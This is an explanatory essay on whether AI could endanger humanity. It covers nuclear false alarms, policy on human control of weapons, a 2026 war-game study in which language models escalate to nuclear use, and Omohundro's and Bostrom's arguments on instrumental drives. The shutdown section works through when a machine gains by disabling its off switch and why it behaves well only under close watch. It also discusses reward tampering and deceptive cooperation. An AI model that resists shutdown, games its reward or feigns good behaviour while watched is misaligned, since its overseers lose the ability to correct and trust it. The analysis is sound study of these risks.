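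The best-known Soviet case came on the night of 26 September 1983. A satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew on duty checked the equipment and found no fault. But the satellite's visual images did not confirm a launch, and the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. By his own account, he thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which the military had accepted for service only the previous December, was prone to false alarms. Investigators later reportedly found that its software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

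Podvig thinks the common claim that Petrov saved the world is somewhat exaggerated. The alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the general staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it. At most, Soviet leaders could have issued a preliminary command, which lets launch orders reach the missiles but does not fire them. They would then have waited for explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating.

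In a memo to Carter that Time quotes, Brown concluded from the American cases that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally mislead, but that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that the same faults could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The Carter administration had recently added to its war plan an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. William Odom, a White House official, objected in a 1979 memo, which the National Security Archive (2019) published, that warning systems were "just not good enough" for this.

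People can both cause and catch false alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site simulated a Chinese attack to impress a visiting party official and forgot, or did not bother, to tell his superiors. The alarm reached the general staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed. In another Soviet incident, in the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the order as a mistake, whereas an automatic system would have obeyed it at every centre.

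### How much is an alarm worth?

A machine should not fire on a warning alone, even when its sensors are good. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that the sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Only about 1 in 11 alarms would then come from a real attack.

Over a million days, there would be about 10 attacks, nearly all of which the sensor would catch, and about 100 false alarms. Only about 10 of the 110 alarms, or 9%, would be real. Although the sensor is accurate, most of its alarms would be false because faults are much more common than attacks.

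A machine that fires on every alarm has a 99.99% chance of getting through a day without a false launch. Its chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.9999^3,650, or about 69%, so it has about a 31% chance of firing falsely within the decade.

The hypothetical sensor gives a false alarm about once in 27 years, far less often than the real ones did. The American warning system gave at least five in the eight months from October 1979, including one in which, according to the National Security Archive, a radar in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile.

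Requiring a second sensor to agree would make a false launch less likely. If two such sensors fail independently, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and the chance of a false launch in ten years falls to about 1 in 27,000. But in 1979 three headquarters saw the same imaginary missiles because the false data had spread from a single source. A machine that treated their screens as independent evidence would have counted three confirmations. Kahn's machine and Perimeter avoid part of this problem by waiting for nuclear explosions, which are much stronger evidence of an attack than a report of missiles in flight. But they still depend on the sensors that detect the explosions and the code that interprets the sensor data.

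Human judgement is a less reliable safeguard in a crisis. Petrov could dismiss the alarm partly because he thought a surprise attack unlikely. Suppose a severe crisis raises the chance of an attack on a given day to 1 in 1,000. With the same sensor, an alarm would now be real about 91% of the time, so a sensible officer would have good reason to believe even a false one. This is why Sagan's point about a crisis is important, and why Brown's "no chance" was too strong.

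### What governments have promised since

Zilberstein said in 2012 that no nuclear state would let a computer launch its warheads. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) also reports Sullivan as saying that neither government had feared the other was about to hand its weapons to AI.

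The statement is good evidence for Zilberstein's view of what governments want. It is weaker evidence about what they will do in a war, because the American account doesn't define human control or include a way to check for it, and because Russia, which inherited Perimeter, took no part in the statement.

Congress made a similar commitment the following month in Section 1638 of the annual defence law. According to CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the law, American policy is that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* shows that legislators presented the section as a "sense of Congress", and the policy sentence contains no penalty for breaking it.

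Encode, a campaign group that helped draft the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy also allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, so long as people keep the final decision. But the errors of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all arose in early warning, so a president in full control of the launch order could still base it on a machine's mistake.

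The U.S. Congress was considering further rules in 2026. A 2026 Senate bill from Kirsten Gillibrand's office would class uses of AI in nuclear command and control as "high-consequence", and a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The annual defence bill passed the House on 22 July but stalled in the Senate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

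### Language models in simulated crises

Zilberstein's reassurance about narrow abilities applies less well to later systems. By 2026, general-purpose language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply, could at least play a national leader in a war game.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was a mistake.

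At least one side made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals in every game. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, compared with 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing.

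GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in every game with a time limit. An officer who had watched only the open-ended games would have thought the model far safer than it was.

Payne cites earlier studies with similar results. In work by Rivera and colleagues from 2024, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne also cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control. This is Kahn's argument for the doomsday machine, and it gives governments a reason to automate that Zilberstein did not mention.

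These results support keeping language models away from launch decisions, but they are poor evidence of how likely a real disaster is. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model's moves may depend on how the researcher describes the countries, the stakes and the available actions. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between scenarios, because no scenario was run both with and without one. The percentages are also rough, because there were so few games that a difference of one would change a model's figure by about seven points.

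The games also leave out most of a real command system. Payne gave each model sole command of a country, but a real order passes through many people, some of whom may refuse it, as the Soviet command centres did in the 1970s. A model is more likely to be used as an adviser or as part of early warning, where people may trust it too much. Soviet officers doubted their alarms partly because they knew the equipment was unreliable. Operators of a better system that had been right for twenty years would have much less reason to doubt it when it was wrong. To find out whether they would still doubt it, researchers would have to test real officers with an AI adviser and only a few minutes to decide.

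## Could people lose control through arms races or dependence on machines?

An officer who has learned to trust a reliable machine may no longer think to overrule it, but he still can. Michael Dyer, the more worried of the two scientists in the Live Science article, described two ways people might lose the ability to overrule machines.

In the first scenario, an arms race in robots ends with one side running rampant. Dyer pointed out that people under attack in a war, by definition, have no control over the robots attacking them. In the second, a society depends too much on robots. A factory that makes robots stops following orders, so people order the power station to cut off its electricity, but robots run the power station and they refuse. People then order the trucks to stop delivering materials, but the drivers are also robots and refuse.

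### What the two scenarios assume

Dyer's remark about the enemy is true of any weapon. A city under bombardment has no control over the bombers, but the air force that sent them does. If one side's robots win the war, the other side suffers a terrible defeat, but the winners are still alive. Everyone would die only if the winners wanted that or lost control of their own machines. The article suggests that the robots might turn on their makers, as Skynet does, but gives no reason why they would.

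An arms race helps explain how governments might give up control they would rather keep. Suppose one fleet of drones needs an operator's approval for each shot, which takes five seconds, and a rival fleet fires in half a second without approval. The second fleet can fire ten shots in the time the first takes to fire one. A government that expects its rival to remove the operators then has a reason to remove its own, even if both would prefer that neither did. But generals don't want an army that might disobey them, so the same race also gives them a reason to insist on reliable machines. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how much time they have for testing.

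The factory scenario requires more to go wrong. Robots must control every point where people could stop the factory, even by crude means such as cutting the power line or blocking the road. These robots must act together and have a reason to disobey, and Dyer gave none. Other researchers argued that a machine might resist being switched off because of its own goal, but that doesn't obviously explain why a truck built to deliver steel would protect the factory's electricity supply.

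The most demanding of these assumptions is that the machines would act together. Suppose that the factory, the power station and the trucks each have a 1% chance of refusing a proper order. If they fail independently, the chance that all three refuse is one in a million. If they all run the same software and share a fault, the chance is close to 1%, which is 10,000 times higher. Independence was a fair guess in 2012, when separate makers supplied separate programs for such jobs, but it would not be if one company's AI ran all three.

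### Handing over the decisions

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted an argument that people could lose control even if no machine ever disobeyed them. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

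Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people. He argued that people would then lose control without choosing to give up power and without machines seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, while society became too complex for people to make those decisions intelligently. People would then depend on the machines to stay alive, so they could not turn them off.

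In this argument, people can lose control without anyone being stupid, because each decision to hand something over is sensible when someone makes it. The reassurance in Live Science that military leaders and companies "probably will not be so stupid" therefore doesn't answer it. Danny Hillis, a computer designer and friend of Joy's, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis meant this to be comforting, but Kaczynski expected people to lose control in the same way.

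People already depend on systems they cannot switch off, but they can still repair parts of them. A modern city would be in serious trouble after a few weeks without electricity, yet engineers can replace a faulty transformer while the rest of the grid keeps running. So the argument depends on whether the machines' decisions would become too complex for people to correct. People can often check a decision they could not have made themselves. Patients who could never have designed a drug, for example, can learn from a medical trial whether it works. Checking is much harder when the results take decades to appear, or when the machines also collect the evidence.

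Dependence on machines would not by itself cause extinction either, since machines that run society well would keep people alive. Joy found a possible link between dependence and extinction in the work of Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He compared this to what happened after a land bridge joined the Americas, when northern mammals displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. But he added that governments could tax the robot industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. Extinction by this route would therefore also require governments to fail to protect people from the market.

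Kaczynski also considered a future in which a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs other people's work. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity, and a gentler one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. The elite would survive in both cases, so neither would be human extinction in the strict sense.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, automatic systems in the American stock market interacted faster than anyone could follow. Investors were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, put their value at $4.1 billion. Mother Jones named the seller as Waddell &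 Reed, a Kansas investment firm. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the regulators had not named the firm, and that it had denied intending to disrupt the market.

The seller had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it sold. If panic raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program's target for the next minute would rise from 900 to 4,500. A person would probably have slowed down as the price fell, but the program had no rule for that.

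Other firms' high-speed programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, according to the regulators' final report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This reselling counted as volume, so the first program sold faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. CNNMoney called this the largest one-day drop on record, which was true only of points lost during the day, because the index had recovered much of the loss by the close.

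The fall stopped after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Buyers came back, and by about three o'clock most shares were trading near their earlier prices. Regulators took much longer to understand what had happened. They gathered data on more than 19 billion shares for a 151-page preliminary report, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). They released their final findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, as CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records.

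Anyone worried about dependence could point out that no program in the crash was faulty or hostile. Each followed its own rule, and together they did something none of their owners wanted. They did great damage without the shared aim that Dyer's machines needed. A sceptic could reply that people had foreseen this general kind of trouble and installed a safeguard, that it worked, and that nobody died. The sceptic's reading fits the facts better, but accidents on a stock exchange are unusually easy to recover from. Officials can pause trading for five seconds without hurting anyone and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but they can't pause a missile in flight or cancel the strike afterwards.

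### What a takeover would need

The most detailed sceptical reply to this kind of scenario came from P. W. Singer, a political scientist who had interviewed soldiers, scientists and insurgents for a book on military robots. *Gaming the Robot Revolution* (Singer, 2009) set out four conditions that machines would have to meet to take over the world.

The machines would need a survival instinct or a will to power. Armies wanted the opposite, because they used robots to take risks in place of soldiers. As one American officer told Singer, "When a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother." The machines would also need to be more intelligent than people but have no empathy or ethics. Singer thought this might be possible eventually, but his robot vacuum cleaner still got stuck under his sofa. The machines would have to fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without help, and people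 would have to have lost every way of overriding them.

Singer's best example was the Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone that could take off, fly 3,000 miles, stay in the air for 24 hours, return and land by itself, but only if people on the ground refueled it, repaired it and updated its instructions. Each of these tasks gave people a way to stop the drone by not working, which was better control than they had over Dyer's factory, where they had to give an order that the robots would obey. In 2009 practically every military robot depended on people in this way, including the more than 7,000 drones and 12,000 ground robots that Singer counted in the American forces.

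Singer's conditions are less useful as a test for extinction because they describe machines that take over and stay in charge. A machine that killed everyone by mistake would not need a will to power or the ability to repair itself afterwards. The programs in the flash crash had no will to power either. Singer allowed that a superintelligent machine might find a way around each barrier. He ended by asking why machines would ever need to plot a takeover "when we already can't do anything important without them", which is close to Kaczynski's argument.

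Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed that argument much further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A state that depends on its workers' taxes has a reason to keep those workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did nearly all the work, that reason would weaken, and so would people's power to strike or to refuse to fight. Companies that left decisions to AI would outcompete those that waited for people to decide, and the wealth they gained would buy political and cultural influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over the systems they live under, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. That would be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense, even if no one died.

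One objection is that people would have AI too. If the systems did what their users asked, voters and shareholders could ask to be warned when they were losing influence, and act while they still had their votes and shares. On that view, the danger is still AI that does not do what people want. Retired people are also a partial counterexample, since they keep their votes and savings without working. But today's workers support them partly because they expect to retire themselves, and that reason would not apply in an economy run by machines. Kulveit and colleagues can also answer that knowing about a race does not get anyone out of it, because a company that slowed down to protect people's influence could still lose to one that did not. Their argument is more careful than Kaczynski's because it explains why institutions might stop serving people, but it is still weakest in its last step,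 from people having little power to human extinction.

### The weapons dispute of November 2012

While these arguments dealt with distant futures, governments and campaigners were already debating whether armies should let machines choose whom to kill. Two documents published within two days of each other framed that debate, though neither was about extinction.

The first was *Losing Humanity* (2012), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. It distinguished three kinds of weapon. Those with a human *in* the loop attack only on a person's command. Those with a human *on* the loop attack by themselves, but a person can override them. Those with a human *out of* the loop attack without any human input. The report called this last kind "fully autonomous", along with weapons whose human supervisor has so little real control that the supervision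 is only nominal. Such weapons did not yet exist, but some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years.

Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It argued that the laws of war require judgements no robot could make, such as telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. It also argued that robots would feel no compassion, so a dictator could use them against his own people without worrying that his troops would change sides. Leaders might go to war more readily if none of their soldiers would die. And if a robot killed unlawfully, it would be hard to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible. Supporters of the weapons replied that robots would not kill out of fear or anger, as soldiers sometimes do. Better machines might weaken the claim about judgement, which depended on the technology of the time.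 But they would strengthen the worry about dictators, because a more obedient and capable robot army would be more useful to a tyrant.

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called it the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the rule does not specify what level is appropriate.

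The directive let three kinds of system go through the normal approval process:

- Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected could use lethal force. If an unmanned one lost its radio link, it could not go on to pick new targets.
- Autonomous weapons under human supervision could defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but could not select people as targets.
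- Other autonomous weapons could use only non-lethal means, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

Three senior officials had to approve anything else before development and again before use. If there was an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary could waive most of the requirements, but not the legal review.

Critics of autonomous weapons disagreed about how restrictive the directive was. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), a copy of the Human Rights Watch analysis, describes a policy that for up to ten years allowed full autonomy only for non-lethal force, unless senior officials waived the restriction. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, thought the directive presumed that the United States would build and use such weapons. The text supports Gubrud more than Human Rights Watch, because officials could approve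 a lethal autonomous weapon through the ordinary route of three signatures, without an emergency waiver. The directive placed checks on a programme that could go ahead. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that a new version issued in January 2023 did not radically change it.

Some of the checks were relevant to the larger fear of losing control. Engineers had to test for unexpected behaviour in complex conditions, the kind of failure that caused the flash crash. But the directive did not apply to autonomous systems for cyber operations, so software like the Stuxnet worm fell outside it.

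### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the dispute over human control reached the American courts. According to Anthropic's court filing, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon first used the company's Claude models in March 2025. Six months later, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk, which kept its models out of defence work.

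Anthropic opposed autonomous weapons on the grounds that current AI models were not dependable enough to select and attack targets without people, according to the conservative commentary site PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The Pentagon was also worried about reliability, but its concern was that Claude might not act when needed. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage.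 A court in California had already sided with Anthropic in a separate case in August.

In Dyer's factory, people give lawful orders and machines refuse them. Claude had already refused some requests from government users, according to the court, but it did so because its maker had trained it to. The case is therefore poor evidence that machines will develop aims of their own. It does show that a machine's builders and users may disagree about what it should refuse, a complication Dyer left out. Users can see a restriction as a loss of control even when the builders consider it a safeguard.

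On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, saying that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case.

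### The UN talks

The treaty Human Rights Watch proposed still did not exist in late 2026. In November 2013, a year after *Losing Humanity*, 117 countries agreed to hold a first meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already covers mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the convention's members agreed to spend two more years developing rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

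About 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision to extend talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. But Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that governments had settled for talking about the issue for the 14th year.

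Autonomous weapons seem to have arrived sooner than the experts of 2012 expected. Activists told the Los Angeles Times that armed drones able to strike targets independently were already in use in some conflicts. It is hard to establish how independently these drones act because public information often does not reveal how far people were involved in a particular attack (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

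Any one of the 128 countries in the convention can block new rules, so some observers want to negotiate elsewhere. Campaigners hope that a treaty among willing countries might discourage the rest from using such weapons against people. But if the largest arms producers stayed out, the treaty would not bind the countries most likely to enter the arms race that Dyer described.

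## Why would a machine harm people if nobody told it to?

An autonomous weapon kills because somebody built it to. The robots in Dyer's factory had no orders to harm anyone, and he never explained why they would rebel. Singer thought machines would need a survival instinct or a will to power before they rebelled. Between 2006 and 2012, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed an explanation that requires neither. They argued that a capable machine could endanger people while pursuing a goal as harmless as winning at chess.

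### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He gave a ten-minute version that March at a conference on AGI in Memphis, where an earlier speaker had discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he replied that chess robots could be harmful too.

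Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. A robot built to play chess can't play once someone turns it off, so if it can foresee this, it will try to prevent it. With more computers it could play more and better chess, so it has a reason to break into other people's machines and copy itself onto them. Its goal doesn't include avoiding harm to the owners, so he said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

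The robot would also have a reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help in every later game. But a mistake that altered its goal would spoil those games, so it would guard the goal. Omohundro compared such a change to an arsonist talking a book lover into burning books. By the book lover's present standards, the change would be a disaster, even if they were quite content afterward.

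Omohundro expected such machines to become more consistent over time. A person might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If they pay $10 for each move to a city they prefer, they will spend $30 to end up where they started, and they could repeat the loop indefinitely. A machine that could inspect its own design would try to remove flaws like this. As it did so, he argued, it would come closer to acting as if it gave every outcome a score, weighted each score by the outcome's probability, and chose the action with the highest total.

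Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to stay out of trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. The chess robot would guard its off switch for the same sort of reason.

### A 10% chance of a shutdown

Suppose a machine is certain to finish its task if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 90%, and disabling the switch would raise that to 100%. This is true whether the task is to cure malaria or to count grains of sand, so the machine can have a reason to disable the switch even if nobody programmed it to care about its own survival.

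The result changes if tampering is risky. If the owners have a 20% chance of catching the machine, and would then certainly shut it down, disabling the switch lowers its chance of success from 90% to 80%, so it does better to leave the switch alone. If the chance of getting caught falls to 5%, tampering gives it a 95% chance of success and becomes worthwhile. The same machine, with the same goal, would therefore behave well only under close supervision, and its owners could easily mistake that behaviour for good intentions.

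The argument might fail if the machine's goal is to finish the task unless its owners call it off. In the calculation, accepting a shutdown would then count as a success, so the machine would gain nothing by resisting. But if a shutdown counts as much as finishing, a machine with a hard task might find it easier to provoke its owners into calling it off. If the designers instead add obedience as a rule separate from the goal, the machine has a reason to get around the rule. Omohundro thought an intelligent system would treat any such barrier as a problem to solve. That is plausible for a system already much smarter than its designers, but less so for the earlier versions on which they would test the rule.

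### Can a superintelligence have a stupid goal?

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other, and Bostrom thought a machine could similarly become more intelligent without its goal becoming any wiser. A brilliant machine might therefore have a goal that many people feel it would reject as a waste of time, such as calculating the digits of pi forever. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

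Yudkowsky (2006) had already tried to explain why people find this hard to accept, in a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He pointed out that every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was human, so people predict what another mind will do by imagining themselves in its place. His example was old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Yudkowsky imagined a map of all possible minds, in which humans occupy a tiny circle in one corner and AIs could be almost anywhere else.

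The map is a good reason not to assume that a machine will share human feelings, but it is a poor guide to which machines people will build. Engineers want products that are useful to them, so they will rule out most of the designs on the map before they start. Bostrom's thesis has the same limit, because it covers only which combinations are possible. He noted that it might still be hard in practice to give a machine any particular goal, including one that respects people.

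### What almost any goal requires

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps the agent reach another goal. For someone who wants to become a doctor, passing exams is an instrumental goal. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a few instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: continuing to exist, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

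Bostrom's version of Omohundro's idea had more qualifications. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any single copy, as long as something with its goal survives. An agent might also win trust by deliberately changing its goals so that it values keeping its promises, and letting others check the change. More intelligence is not always useful either. The larva of the sea squirt, a small marine animal, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom also doubted that every agent would correct its inconsistent beliefs, since they do little harm to an agent that never meets a bookmaker clever enough to offer bets that exploit them.

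Even a machine with a modest goal could keep using more resources. Bostrom considered one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification, so it could check again, then build better instruments to check further. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the machine has no other goal and gives up nothing it values by checking, it has no reason to stop. A designer could avoid this by telling it that 99% certainty is enough, but one who hadn't thought of the problem would have considered the original goal safe.

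Together, the two theses describe a superintelligence that has no interest in people but wants the things they use and depend on. In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The machine might cooperate with people for years if that produced more digits of pi, then turn on them when it expected to calculate more without them. This assumes that the machine could kill everyone, which is a separate question. Bostrom concluded only that nobody should "blithely assume" such a machine would leave human interests alone, and he gave no probability that anyone would build one.

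### The smiling faces

The obvious remedy is to give the machine a goal that includes human welfare. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from people's expressions, and that designers make that happiness what the machines valued. Nobody would have to define happiness, because the machines would learn it from examples.

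Yudkowsky doubted that the machine would learn the goal its makers intended. In his chapter he asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling people would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligence whose goal was to produce whatever the network recognized might fill the galaxy with smiley faces the size of molecules.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. He said that even simple networks could learn to tell a drawing from a face, and that face recognition systems were already identifying individuals in surveillance video. He also thought Yudkowsky's story contradicted itself, because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a person.

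There is no contradiction if one part of the machine sets its goal and another part makes its plans. Hibbard worked with reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns which actions earn it a reward, and he defended the method because it separates a machine's motives from its means of satisfying them. But that separation supports Yudkowsky's argument, because the part that recognises smiles and issues the reward might be crude even if the part that plans is brilliant. The planner could distinguish a picture from a person and still make pictures, because pictures earn the reward. Omohundro described a similar failure in a chess robot whose goal is to increase the number in its record of games won, which it can do by changing the number without playing.

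Even a very good smile detector might not be accurate enough to keep people safe. Suppose it gives a real smile a score of 1 and a microscopic picture of a smile only one-millionth of that. If a person weighs 60 kilograms and a picture weighs a millionth of a gram, the matter in one person would make 60 billion pictures, which would score 60,000 in total, compared with 1 for the person's smile. A machine trying to maximise the total would choose the pictures. An ordinary user would never notice the error, because nobody shows the detector 60 billion microscopic pictures.

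Hibbard could still answer that designers would train the detector on pictures as well, until it gave them a score of zero. That would rule out the smiley faces, but the machine might then drug people to keep them smiling, and the designers would have to rule that out too. The underlying disagreement was whether this process would end. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute thought human values were complex and fragile, so that leaving out one part could ruin the result. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, thought they were fairly robust, since they had changed a great deal over history and already took many forms. His evidence is real, but those changes happened among people, who all had human bodies and feelings.

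### Is the desire to dominate a product of evolution?

Smithsonian Magazine asked in 2012 why robots would want to destroy people. In 2015, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave an evolutionary reason to doubt that they would. He argued that some humans want to dominate others because natural selection favoured ancestors who competed successfully. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that goal need not be conquest. A machine designed by engineers has no such ancestry, so Pinker saw no reason to expect it to want power.

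Pinker's account of intelligence is almost the same as Bostrom's. Both thought that a goal is separate from the ability to achieve it, and Bostrom agreed that a machine might place no value on its own survival. The reply to Pinker is that power can be useful to a machine that has no desire for it. An article in Scientific American gave the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, although nobody gave it an instinct to survive. Pinker's objection works well against Skynet and against Hertling's machines that judge humanity too warlike, but it doesn't answer the coffee example, because the robot's incentive doesn't depend on a desire for power.

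In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel raised a more technical version of the objection. He said that Omohundro's drives would make sense in a population of separate AIs competing for resources, but that the argument seemed to fail without such competition. Muehlhauser answered that the argument had never depended on competition. He was right about self-preservation, because staying on helps a machine achieve its goals even if it has no rivals. Goertzel's point is stronger against the claim that machines will become perfectly consistent, because a machine with no rival to exploit it could keep circular preferences for a long time.

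### Would greater reason bring better morals?

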